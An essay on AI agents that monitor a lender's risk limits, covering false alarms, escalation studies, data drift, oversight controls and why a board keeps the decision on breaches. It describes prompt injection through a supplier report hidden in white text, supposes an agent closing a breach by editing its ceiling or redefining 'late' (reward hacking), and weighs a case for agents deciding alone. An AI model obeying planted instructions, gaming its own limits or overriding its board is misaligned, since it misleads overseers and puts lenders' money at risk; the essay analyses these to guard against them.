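Suppose a branch reports that a software fault gave some customers the wrong payment date. To decide whether the incident is *material*, meaning serious enough that senior people need to know, a language model has to weigh how many customers the fault affected, whether they paid extra fees, and whether the lender broke a rule. It might grade the same report differently on different days, or include a number that isn't in the report. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*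 (2026), voluntary guidance released in February, therefore advises companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation.

The wording of an agent's instructions can also affect how it handles risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that giving agents a simple persona shifted how much risk they took in experiments on joint decisions. The experiments did not involve grading incidents, but a lender that adds "you are a commercially minded risk manager" to its agent's instructions should still test whether fewer incidents then reach the chief executive.

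COSO suggests asking whether a job needs generative AI at all, since simpler automation is sometimes more reliable. For the lender, that means calculating the late-loan rate with ordinary code. The lender can also turn part of the materiality question into a rule, such as "any incident affecting more than 500 customers is material". The language model then only has to find the number of customers, which a person can check against the report. The rule would miss an incident that affects three customers but reveals a fraud, so the lender still needs a judgement about incidents affecting 500 or fewer.

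Code can also check every figure in a draft escalation against the database, but a person has to check whether the evidence supports an explanation, such as a claim that the economy caused the rise in late loans.

The agent's own account of its reasoning is weak evidence. In the experiments with personas, the agents' statements about who was responsible for an outcome had little connection to how they had behaved. A useful log therefore records the agent's inputs and outputs. For processes with a significant impact, COSO's list of what to log includes the instructions, the outputs, the model version and its settings.

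Companies often divide such work among several agents, which creates errors that no single agent makes. One test in *EAIR* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, involves a company whose agents may each approve payments of up to $20 to a customer, subject to a shared cap of $40 a quarter. Three payments of $15 would each be within the limit but would together exceed the cap. In another test, agents successively turn a discussion of a deal into a summary, a database record, a forecast and an email to the customer, and the testers look for facts that changed along the way. A fixed rule can score the first test, but the second needs a language model as judge.

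### Why most alerts can be false

Incident reports, samples and forecasts produce false alarms, but comparing a complete count with a ceiling does not. Suppose the agent assesses 2,000 readings a month from these three sources, of which 20 are true breaches, and that it catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other readings.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True breach | 19 | 1 | 20 |
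| No breach | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 118 | 1,882 | 2,000 |

Only 19 of the 118 alerts, or 16%, are real. The share is low because breaches are rare, not because the agent is especially inaccurate. The 5% of other readings that it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of breaches that it catches. If a recession raised the number of breaches to 100, 95 of the same agent's 190 alerts would be real, or half. A vendor's figure for the share of alerts that are real is therefore of little use unless the customer's breaches are about as common as those in the vendor's data.

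Checking all 118 alerts at half an hour each would take 59 hours a month. The risk manager that Luttenton and colleagues imagine has five hours a week for risk management, which is enough time to check fewer than half of them.

The lender can reduce the load by making the agent harder to trigger. Many agents score each reading and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. If the scores for breaches and the scores for other readings follow two bell curves of the same width, moving the threshold has the following effects.

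| Alert threshold | Breaches caught | Other readings flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 19.6 | 198 | 0.4 |
| As above | 95% | 5% | 19.0 | 99 | 1.0 |
| High | 83% | 1% | 16.6 | 20 | 3.4 |
| Very high | 58% | 0.1% | 11.6 | 2 | 8.4 |

Moving from the second row to the third removes 79 false alarms a month and misses 2.4 more breaches, or about 34 fewer false alarms for each extra missed breach. This is worthwhile only if missing a breach costs the lender less than checking 34 false alarms, which seems unlikely for anything near the ceiling. Moving from the second row to the first means checking about 180 more false alarms for each extra breach caught, and a reasonable board might decline. Whoever set the ceiling should choose the row, for the same reason they should choose how to treat doubtful samples.

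A second check can work better than a stricter threshold if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another system reviews the 118 alerts, is just as accurate, and errs independently of the first. About 18 real alerts and 5 false ones would remain, and the two systems together would miss two breaches. COSO recommends comparing independent models in this way. But two models that read the same misleading report may well make the same mistake, and then the second check removes far fewer false alarms. Members of a Bank of England advisory group warned that failures can be correlated even when the underlying models differ (AI Consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

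### What the accuracy tests have found

A close published comparison comes from anti-money-laundering work, where software flags suspicious payments and staff decide which cases to pursue. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of sorting those alerts. Fixed rules and thresholds caught 78% of the cases that deserved escalation, but only 18% of the cases they escalated deserved it, close to the 16% in the example above.

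The paper also scores each method by *F1*, which combines those two percentages and equals 1 if there are no errors. The rules scored 0.29. A language model working from the limited details in the alert scored 0.41, worse than older kinds of machine learning. When the system also retrieved relevant evidence for the model, the score rose to 0.59, and the paper's full method reached 0.62. Most of the improvement over the unaided model came from better evidence. This is encouraging for a company that can't build its own model but controls its own records.

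However, F1 is a poor guide to where a lender should set its alert threshold, because it gives equal weight to missed breaches and false alarms. Of the four thresholds in the table above, the very high one has the best F1, at 0.69, but it misses 8 of the 20 breaches. The threshold in the second row has an F1 of only 0.28.

An agent can also fail by not checking current data. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put 11 language models in charge of a simulated company's finances over many months. The company survived in only 16% of the trials, and five models never kept it in business. Two experienced finance professionals did far better with the same tools. Some models tried to raise money but almost never closed the books, which would have given them an up-to-date view of the company. Running a company is much harder than monitoring one, and the test is from March 2026, so newer models may do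 better. But the lender can easily avoid this failure by having a scheduled program fetch the data every night, whether or not the language model requests it.

### Whether an agent hands over the right cases

An agent can refer an incident to a person when its confidence is low. This works only if its confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right in about 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. It also needs a sensible threshold below which it refers an incident.

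*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives such a rule. Suppose the loss from acting on a wrong answer is *R* times the loss from asking a person, and the agent is right with probability *p*. If the loss from asking is 1, the expected loss from acting is *R*(1 − *p*), so the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*R*. For example, if the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

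Under the rule, an agent should pass on all 118 alerts if missing a breach costs more than about six times as much as checking an alert, even though dismissing them all would be right 84% of the time. Only about one alert in 6.2 is a real breach, so finding each breach takes an average of about 6.2 checks.

Miscalibration changes when an agent acts instead of asking. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 15 points will act when its true chance of being right is only 60%. The expected loss from acting is then 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for asking.

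DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan and whether readers found a comment toxic. Each model predicted the decision, then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a person. In most tests, the model also received a hint about how accurate a prediction based on the available facts would be.

All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they escalated half their cases varied greatly. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its fitted figure was above 100%. Neither size nor design predicted these differences. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore see far fewer escalations without changing its policy.

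The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation, or 66%. Averages can conceal miscalibration. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low in one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one set of comments. The lender would therefore need to test calibration separately for complaints, incident reports and supplier documents.

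Better instructions helped somewhat, but training worked best. With errors costing four times as much as escalation, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, chose correctly between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Telling it the costs raised this only to 64%, but also letting it reason at length raised it to 79%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's figure from 65% to 87%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it had never seen.

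That last result depends on the hint. Without it, the trained model made up accuracy figures and was right about 84% of the time. Training can teach a model to apply the rule, but somebody still has to measure how accurate the model is on each kind of case. The eight models were also small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest systems. Predictions were scored against what people had decided, so a model that disagreed with a bad lending decision was marked wrong.

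Whether an agent should hand a case to a person depends on how serious an error would be as well as how confident the agent is. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) combines the two by multiplying the probability of error by its severity. If an agent is 95% sure about both a misfiled complaint with a severity of 0.1 and a possible breach with a severity of 1, the risks are 0.005 and 0.05, so the possible breach should go to a person well before the complaint does. Sarker has tested the method only on synthetic decisions. A confirmed tolerance breach goes to people however confident the agent is.

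No published study seems to measure how often monitoring agents catch tolerance breaches in a working company, or how many false alarms they raise. The money-laundering and escalation tests each cover part of the job. A company that wants a figure for the whole job has to measure it on its own past breaches.

### How widely firms use them

Many financial firms now use AI agents, but few let them act alone. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% were adopting AI agents, though more than half of those adopters were still running pilots. 57% were at least piloting some form of AI to detect fraud, and 54% to model credit risk. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and 37% had fewer than roughly 50 employees, so the results may not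 represent large banks.

In October 2026, the Bank of England published a more recent survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In most cases, the agent supported a decision that a person made and carried out. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% of firms had given agents high-impact decisions, such as executing trades or making payments, or planned to.

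The two surveys asked different firms different questions, so the gap between 52% and 80% doesn't show that adoption rose that much in a year. Neither survey gives a figure for agents that compare a firm's risks with thresholds its board has set. A fraud detector that blocks a stolen card and an agent that reports late loans to the board would both count as AI for managing risk, and the first is probably much more common.

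### Drift, manipulation and silence

An agent that passes its tests can become unreliable months later, even if no one changes it. One cause is *data drift*, which means that the incoming data no longer resemble the data used to build or test the system. Suppose the lender's agent identifies borrowers in difficulty partly from messages about lost jobs. If the lender starts lending to self-employed drivers, who write about repair bills instead, the agent will miss more of the borrowers in difficulty.

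The number of alerts may hardly change when the agent starts missing more risks. If its catch rate falls from 95% to 80%, it raises 16 real alerts a month instead of 19, and the total falls from 118 to 115. Nobody would notice, because chance alone moves the number of false alarms by about ten from month to month. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* suggests watching, among other things, how often staff override the system. That would help if false alarms were multiplying, but staff cannot override an alert that the agent never raised, so the share of alerts they reject would rise only from 84% to 86%.

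A supplier can cause a similar problem overnight by updating its model. Members of the AI Consortium noted that firms have limited control over such changes, which often come at short notice. COSO describes a supplier's update that made a legal team's software for reading scanned contracts less accurate. The team noticed this through its monitoring and went back to the old version within 24 hours. The lender could do the same only if its contract let it keep an old version and it had a fixed set of test documents to run after every update.

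People can also mislead an agent on purpose. A branch manager who learns that the word "fraud" triggers an alert can write "irregularity" instead. In *prompt injection*, a more direct method, someone hides instructions in a document, and the language model follows them as if they came from the company. A supplier's report might contain, in white text on a white page, an instruction for any AI system to grade the supplier as low risk. This doesn't work on a fixed rule, which doesn't follow instructions in documents, but false figures can still mislead it.

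COSO recommends filters for malicious instructions, but the lender shouldn't rely on a filter to catch every one. It can limit the damage by preventing the part of the agent that reads outside documents from changing a status or closing an alert. It can also compare each report with evidence the supplier doesn't control, such as the lender's own record of late deliveries.

The most awkward failure occurs when an indicator stops working but the dashboard still looks normal. Suppose the lender has 100,000 loans, of which 4,200 are late, and one branch's file fails to arrive. That branch has 18,000 loans, including 1,400 late ones. From the data it received, the agent correctly calculates a late rate of 3.4% (2,800 of 82,000 loans), which is comfortably within tolerance, but the true rate is 4.2%.

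A language model can make this worse by writing fluently about whatever data it has. In one of COSO's examples, a marketing team used AI to summarise competitors' product launches. A data feed stopped updating after its supplier changed the connection, and the summaries kept appearing but omitted a major competitor's new product. The team then added backup feeds, human review and automatic checks on the age of its data.

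Simple checks would also catch the missing branch. Code can confirm each night that every branch's file has arrived, carries today's date and contains about as many loans as yesterday's. If a check fails, the code should set the status to "not measurable" before the language model writes anything. The lender can also add a fictitious breach to a test copy of the data each week. If no alert arrives, something between the data and the chief risk officer's inbox has broken.

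### Monitoring the monitor

COSO's guidance sorts uses of generative AI into eight types, including AI-powered monitoring, and notes that "monitoring systems themselves need monitoring". An appendix lists the main dangers for this type: too many false alarms or missed cases, detection thresholds that drift from their approved settings, staff who stop paying attention to alerts, and unnecessary access to sensitive data. It suggests controls under the five headings of COSO's internal control framework, which is separate from its framework for enterprise risk management.

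| Heading | What COSO suggests | How the lender might apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Name people to lead the monitoring, define its scope, and keep written steps for investigations | The head of risk analytics answers for the agent |
| Risk assessment | Set acceptable rates of false alarms and missed cases; consider privacy | Accept about 100 false alarms and one missed breach a month |
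| Control activities | Tune thresholds using feedback, put expiry dates on rules that suppress alerts, and require two people to change the detection logic | Mute one branch's alerts for two weeks while it changes software |
| Information and communication | Keep alerts in one case system and report performance to governing bodies | Report the catch rate to the risk committee every quarter |
| Monitoring activities | Test against past cases, recalibrate, and review the quality of closed cases | Run the agent on last year's known breaches |

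The expiry dates are particularly useful because, without them, someone could mute a noisy alert for a sensible reason and then change jobs, and two years later nobody would remember that the branch has no alerts. COSO also suggests tracking how long the company takes to detect and close a case, and what share of the detection rules have an owner and a review date.

COSO's example shows why the tests should cover unfamiliar data. A system that looked for duplicate suppliers in a company's records failed to match new suppliers with existing entries when staff added them in a local currency format. Testing on the old records alone would not have revealed the problem. The company fixed it by converting all currency fields to one format first.

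Tuning from feedback needs more care than COSO's short list suggests. Every month, the lender's staff see and complain about 99 false alarms, but they don't see the missed breach. If the data team responds only to what staff report, it will keep raising the alert threshold. COSO asks for reviews of closed cases, which can reveal real alerts that somebody dismissed too quickly. These reviews can't reveal a breach that never triggered an alert, because no case was opened.

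The lender therefore has to look for the missed breach among the 1,882 readings that raised no alert. A random sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of including it, so it makes more sense to sample mostly readings that scored just below the threshold, plus a few random ones in case the scores are misleading. Testing the agent on known past breaches measures its catch rate more directly, but the lender needs plenty of them. If the agent catches 19 out of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 75% to almost 100%. Catching 190 out of 200 narrows the range to about 91% to 98%.

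These results can also have thresholds. In another of COSO's examples, a company retrains its expense-monitoring model whenever either the monthly catch rate or the share of alerts that are real falls below a set level. People test the new version alongside the old one, and the control's owner and the reviewers both sign off before it goes live. The lender's board could also set a minimum catch rate, so that a failing agent is treated as a risk with a status and an owner.

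A chain of monitors checking other monitors can end because, in practice, each added monitor is simpler than the last. A language model that grades incidents is hard to check, but a program that confirms whether last night's files arrived is a few lines long, and a person can confirm that the program ran by looking for its daily message.

Firms seem to do less of this than they should. In the British survey, checks before launch were more common than monitoring afterwards. Firms also understood bought systems less well than their own. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for those from suppliers. For the most important bought systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, Legal 500 reports. A supplier can describe how its model performs in general but probably hasn't tested it on this lender's incident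 reports.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results. These were the firms' views, not the Bank's policy.

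The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published in October 2026, support the same conclusion without adding any rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that good practice includes continuing monitoring and clear escalation routes. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists failure to adapt monitoring as systems changed among the poor practices. The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerable customers without proper testing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The warning applies to risk monitoring as well, because spotting a material incident from a report is much like spotting a vulnerable customer from a conversation.

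American banks have less guidance. Sarker points out that the OCC's revised guidance on managing models, issued in 2026, leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A national bank can still follow COSO's suggestions, and its existing duties to identify and report breaches still apply when an agent does the monitoring.

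## Why an agent may not resolve a tolerance breach alone

Suppose the lender has done all this testing, and one night its agent correctly reports a late-loan rate of 4.2%. The agent also finds the cause, growth in lending to new borrowers, and calculates that the rate would fall to 3.8% if those borrowers made up 30% of loans. It is technically able to change the lending rules before anyone arrives at work. But the status table used earlier doesn't allow this, because only the board or its delegate can *resolve* a tolerance breach, which means ending it by reducing the risk, accepting it, changing the limit or correcting the measurement.

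The rule that an agent may not close a tolerance breach alone usually comes from the company's own policy. For most companies, no law forbids the agent to act. Company law does restrict who can be a director, and supervisors and voluntary guidance call for human oversight of important decisions.

### Where the bar comes from

Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be human. Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so an AI system can't be a voting member of one either. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director and lets another company fill a second seat, but software can't be a director because it is neither a human being nor a company.

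These rules don't settle what directors may leave to software. Delaware directors can delegate most of the work of running a company, but the courts don't let them delegate their core duties. In Britain, the standard articles of association (a company's internal rules) let directors delegate their powers to any person or committee they choose, but software isn't legally a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which American judges often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So if the lender's board installs a program that tightens lending at 4.0%, a court would probably treat the tightening as the company's own act. No leading case has settled how much discretion a board may leave to a program.

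Financial supervisors have been more specific about AI, though not about breaches. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite and clear accountabilities for AI, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports. Institutions should also consider how autonomous a system is when they assess its risk, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

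Institutions should meet the guidelines' sections on board oversight and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and those on controls by 7 October 2028. The later date applies to human oversight, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take this into account when judging how risky an institution is.

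Singapore also has a voluntary framework for AI agents in any industry, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026. IMDA asks organisations to limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable, and choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as one that is high-stakes or irreversible. Accepting a risk above the board's ceiling looks like a high-stakes action, but each organisation decides whether to make it a checkpoint. IMDA's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on international guidance, recommends expanding an agent's use gradually, by user group, system access or level of risk, so that its overseers learn how far to trust it.

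That international guidance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests that boards set boundaries for AI when they set risk appetite, for example by prohibiting fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Firms would also define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval. The final version, published on 15 October, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB presents these practices as optional and says it does not intend to create an international standard, but a briefing from the law firm Skadden, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence supervisors.

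Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that score individual borrowers, but not an agent that only compares the lender's overall late-loan rate with a ceiling. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 mainly requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system. It requires human confirmation before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm the match. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, but the EU has postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

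The main COSO and ISO texts on risk do not explicitly bar an agent from resolving a tolerance breach alone. ISO 31000, which dates from 2018, has no rule about AI agents. COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI comes closer, recommending "segregating GenAI assistance from authoritative decisioning" in areas of significant impact so that people don't rely on the system too heavily or stop using their own judgement. But the same guidance describes an agent that matches accounting records and posts the entries by itself whenever its confidence is high enough, so COSO evidently accepts that software can complete some work alone.

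A company that wants to prohibit the agent from closing a breach therefore has to do so in its own policy. At most companies, it would be wrong for a staff manual to attribute this prohibition to the law. The wording "Our board reserves this decision" would be accurate, and staff could see from it who can change the rule.

### Authority and accountability

When the lender's directors allow a late-loan rate of 4.5%, they put other people's money at risk. They have the authority to do this because the shareholders elected them and can remove them. The agent's permissions come from an administrator who gave it access to a database. That access doesn't authorize it to accept the same risk, just as a payroll clerk whose login can change anyone's salary isn't authorized to award pay rises.

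The board can still make a decision in advance and have software carry it out. Compare two instructions:

- If the rate passes 4.0%, stop lending to new borrowers until they make up 30% of loans.
- If the rate passes 4.0%, do whatever is best for the company.

Under the first kind of instruction, the agent only applies a response the directors chose, while under the second it decides how much risk the shareholders will bear. A board can tell which kind it has given by asking whether the directors could have predicted the response from the instruction and the figures. Many instructions fall in between, such as "choose the cheapest of these three plans". If the directors would be content with any of the three, they can fairly be said to have made the decision. What an agent may do under such instructions needs its own section.

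A related argument is that nobody can hold an agent to account. It can't lose a bonus or a job, and no court can ban it from being a director. But courts and tribunals can usually hold a person or company responsible for what it does. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for the bad advice it gave a customer about a fare. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

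Regulators can also hold individuals responsible. In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. A supplier had done much of the work, and the regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed the supplier properly. A chief risk officer who deploys an agent without checking it could be in a similar position.

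The person who answers for a decision may have had no chance to affect it. If the agent accepts 4.5% at two in the morning and the chief risk officer reads about it at nine, punishing the officer is unfair and won't prevent much. A trader could also break a limit overnight, but the trader can also be fired, and knowing this helps keep traders within their limits. With an agent, the threat of punishment can influence only the people who decide what it may do.

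The FSB's June draft suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees" as their numbers grew. CNA reports that the final version dropped the idea and warned that "AI agents do not reason like humans". An employee told to "bring the rate below 4.0%" knows that changing the definition of a late loan doesn't count, but an agent may not.

### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no one person can both do something wrong and hide it. Barings, a British bank, lacked this separation in Singapore, where Nick Leeson ran both futures trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades. He hid his losses in an account numbered 88888, and they had reached about £827 million by the time the bank collapsed in February 1995. If someone else had run the settlement office, he would have needed that person's help or inattention to hide the losses. An English court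 later disqualified several Barings executives from being company directors, and held that directors who delegate a task still have to supervise it.

An agent that measures the late-loan rate and can also edit the ceiling is in Leeson's position. It could end the 4.2% breach by changing the limit from 4.0 to 4.5 in a settings file, or by counting loans as late after 45 days instead of 30. Neither change would reduce what borrowers owe. People have done this too, at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, but an agent could do it in a second and without intending to conceal anything. If its goal is to keep the number of open breaches low, editing the limit is the easiest way to do that. AI systems do sometimes find such shortcuts, and the FSB lists this behavior, called *reward hacking*, among the risks of agents.

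The lender can prevent this by dividing up the work.

| Duty | What the agent may do | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Set the ceiling | Supply evidence | Board |
| Define "late" and choose the model | Propose a change | Risk function, with board approval if the change moves the ceiling in effect |
| Measure the rate and assign a status | All of it | Risk function, which checks samples |
| Choose a response to a breach | Draft options and forecasts | Board or its delegate |
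| Change the lending rules | Only what the board has authorised in advance | Head of lending |
| Close the breach | Supply new readings | Board or its delegate, after the risk function has checked |

The permissions in the software have to match the table. Giving the agent read-only access to the ceiling is a stronger safeguard than instructing it not to change the ceiling.

Duties should also be divided among the people who look after the agent. COSO recommends that whoever configures an AI system should not also approve or review its outputs. In its example of an agent that posts accounting entries, changing the confidence threshold requires approval from more than one party, a record of the evidence, and a later check on a sample of entries. COSO lists "threshold creep" as a danger. If staff lower the required confidence from 95% to 93% and then to 90%, each change looks minor, but the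 agent ends up posting far more entries that nobody has looked at. A series of small changes can raise a risk ceiling in the same way.

The second approver should be a person, or at least a system that answers to a different person than the first agent does. COSO doesn't require the parties to be people, but a second copy of the same model will often be misled by the same evidence, so its approval might add very little. One administrator may also control both copies and be able to make both approve.

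The agent may well be the first to notice a plain data error, such as on-time payments that looked late because of a bank holiday. Correcting such an error takes no judgement, but it still makes sense for someone in the risk function to confirm the correction, because an agent that can cancel its own alarms could cancel a real one by mistake. Repeating the calculation might take them ten minutes.

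### Choosing between harms

Suppose the agent compares two responses to the 4.2% rate. Stopping loans to new borrowers would cost £3 million in profit and leave a 1% chance that the rate reaches 6.0%, where the lender could lose its funding. Allowing a 4.5% rate for six months would cost nothing up front but leave a 6% chance of reaching 6.0%. Stopping the loans lowers that chance by five percentage points, so it is worth the £3 million if losing the funding would cost more than £60 million (£3 million ÷ 0.05).

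The cost depends on whose losses count. If only the shareholders' losses count, it is perhaps £40 million, and the lender should allow 4.5%. If the losses of staff, suppliers and funders count too, it might be £90 million, and the lender should stop lending to new borrowers. So two people could agree on every forecast and still choose different plans. Neither figure includes losses to people with short credit histories who would have to borrow from a worse lender.

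Within the limits of company law, the directors can decide whose losses should count, a question that better forecasts can't settle. They could write their answer down for the agent to apply, which would work for choices they had thought about in advance. But people often find out what they think about a trade-off only when they face a real one, and a breach tends to raise considerations nobody wrote down. For example, the cheapest plan might close the only branch in a poor town. An agent with a formula that omits the effect on the town would still choose that plan.

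The same difficulty arises when reducing one type of risk increases another. Nagaraj and Lee leave any trade between financial loss and data exposure to a risk committee or the board. An agent that reduced late loans by collecting more personal data about applicants would be making such a trade, even if its instructions mentioned only late loans.

### Errors that nobody can undo

If the agent pauses lending by mistake on Monday night, staff can resume it on Tuesday, and the lender loses a day's business. If it sells £10 million of late loans to a debt collector, the lender can't easily get the loans back or withdraw the letters the collector has sent to the borrowers. The FSB warns that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or correct an agent's unauthorised actions. It suggests human approval, or two approvals, for transactions above a set value.

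People make irreversible mistakes too, so the case for a review depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose a mistaken sale costs the lender £2 million, the agent is wrong about 5% of sales, and a reviewer would catch 80% of its mistakes. A review then saves an average of £2 million × 0.05 × 0.8 = £80,000 per sale. If it delays each sale by a day, at a cost of £20,000, the lender should review every sale. If the agent were wrong about only 0.5% of sales, a review would save £8,000, less than the delay costs.

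Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the rate is 5.9% and rising, it could pass 6.0% while the lender waits a week for the board, and the funder might not forgive the breach. This is a good reason to give a person or system the power to act quickly, but not to let an agent accept the higher risk, because accepting it doesn't slow the rise.

### The case for letting agents decide

The board might not do better than the agent, though much of the argument so far assumes it would. People approved the changes that hid the breaches at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank. Directors work part-time, read a summary, and rely on managers who may have caused the problem. An agent can read every loan record before it compares the options, and it has no bonus that depends on the answer. If it chooses better responses than the board does, insisting on a board decision makes the company less safe, which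 defeats the purpose of the ceiling.

Waiting also costs money. Suppose the chief executive pauses some lending for the seven days the board takes to decide, and the pause costs £30,000 a day in lost profit. The wait then costs £210,000. If a poor plan costs £3 million more than the board's plan, letting the agent decide costs less on average than waiting as long as it chooses a poor plan in fewer than 7% of breaches (£210,000 ÷ £3 million), which isn't an especially demanding standard.

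Boards already let automated systems approve loans and trade shares without anyone reviewing each decision, and few people would say the directors are neglecting their duties. It may therefore seem odd to trust software with £100 million of loans a month but not with a temporary increase in a limit that involves far less money.

The FSB accepts that caution has drawbacks. Its draft said that a firm without AI may be less able to monitor and manage risks such as fraud, and its final report adds that the firm may also be less competitive, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The draft also said that it is impractical for people to watch agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets this as the main influence on the FSB's recommendations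 for human oversight.

Tolerance breaches, unlike loan approvals and fraud alerts, are rare enough for directors to review each one. A lender that approves thousands of loans a week might have three tolerance breaches a year. If it has many more than that, the directors need to know, because the board has either set the ceiling badly or lost control of the business.

Because breaches are rare, the lender also has little evidence about how well an agent resolves them. To be 95% confident that the agent chooses a poor plan less than 7% of the time, the lender would need to see it handle about 40 breaches in a row without a poor choice. At three breaches a year, that would take more than 13 years, and the model would have changed many times by then. Testing the agent on past breaches at other firms, or on simulated ones, would be worthwhile. But even a historical test needs someone to judge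 the answers, because nobody knows for certain what would have happened if SVB had chosen differently.

The cost of delay depends on who else could decide. If the board has authorised its risk committee's chair and the chief executive to act together within a day, waiting costs £30,000 instead of £210,000. The agent would then come out ahead only if it chose a poor plan in fewer than 1% of breaches. A company that worries about slow decisions can avoid most of the cost of delay by delegating to people who can be reached quickly.

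The comparison with loan approvals is weaker than it looks. A system that approves £100 million of loans works within lending rules and a total amount at risk that the directors have approved, whereas resolving a tolerance breach can mean changing the limits they set. If the agent only chose among responses the board had already approved, the comparison would be fair and would justify letting the agent act.

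The argument from accuracy still has force. If good evidence one day showed that agents choose better responses than boards, a board would need an excellent reason to ignore their advice. But the board could follow that advice and still make the decision itself, with a short delay.

### AI members of boards

Some organisations have announced that an AI system has joined their board. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its AI system, SKAI, had become a voting board member. The legal force of that vote is doubtful because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons, though the fund also has a law of its own. Even if the vote counts, SKAI can't decide anything alone. With an even number of human directors, its vote would change the result only when they split equally.

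Earlier AI appointments were more modest than their publicity. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed biotechnology companies. In practice it was closer to an observer, but the human directors agreed not to make an investment unless its analysis supported the deal. In 2016, Tieto, a Finnish software company, gave a system called Alicia T a vote on the management team of one business unit. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed a non-voting AI observer in 2024.

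VITAL's arrangement is the most useful of these for risk management because a program with a veto can stop a company from taking a risk but can't commit it to one. The lender could adopt a version of this by requiring the agent's forecast to stay below 6.0% before the board accepts a higher late-loan rate. The veto shouldn't be absolute, because British directors have a legal duty to exercise independent judgement and the forecast might be wrong. The board could keep the power to overrule the agent as long as it records why.

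None of these organisations appears to have published a test of whether the AI improved the board's decisions. SKAI and its predecessors are evidence that boards are willing to hear from AI systems, but they barely help to settle whether a board should let one resolve a breach.

### What better agents would change

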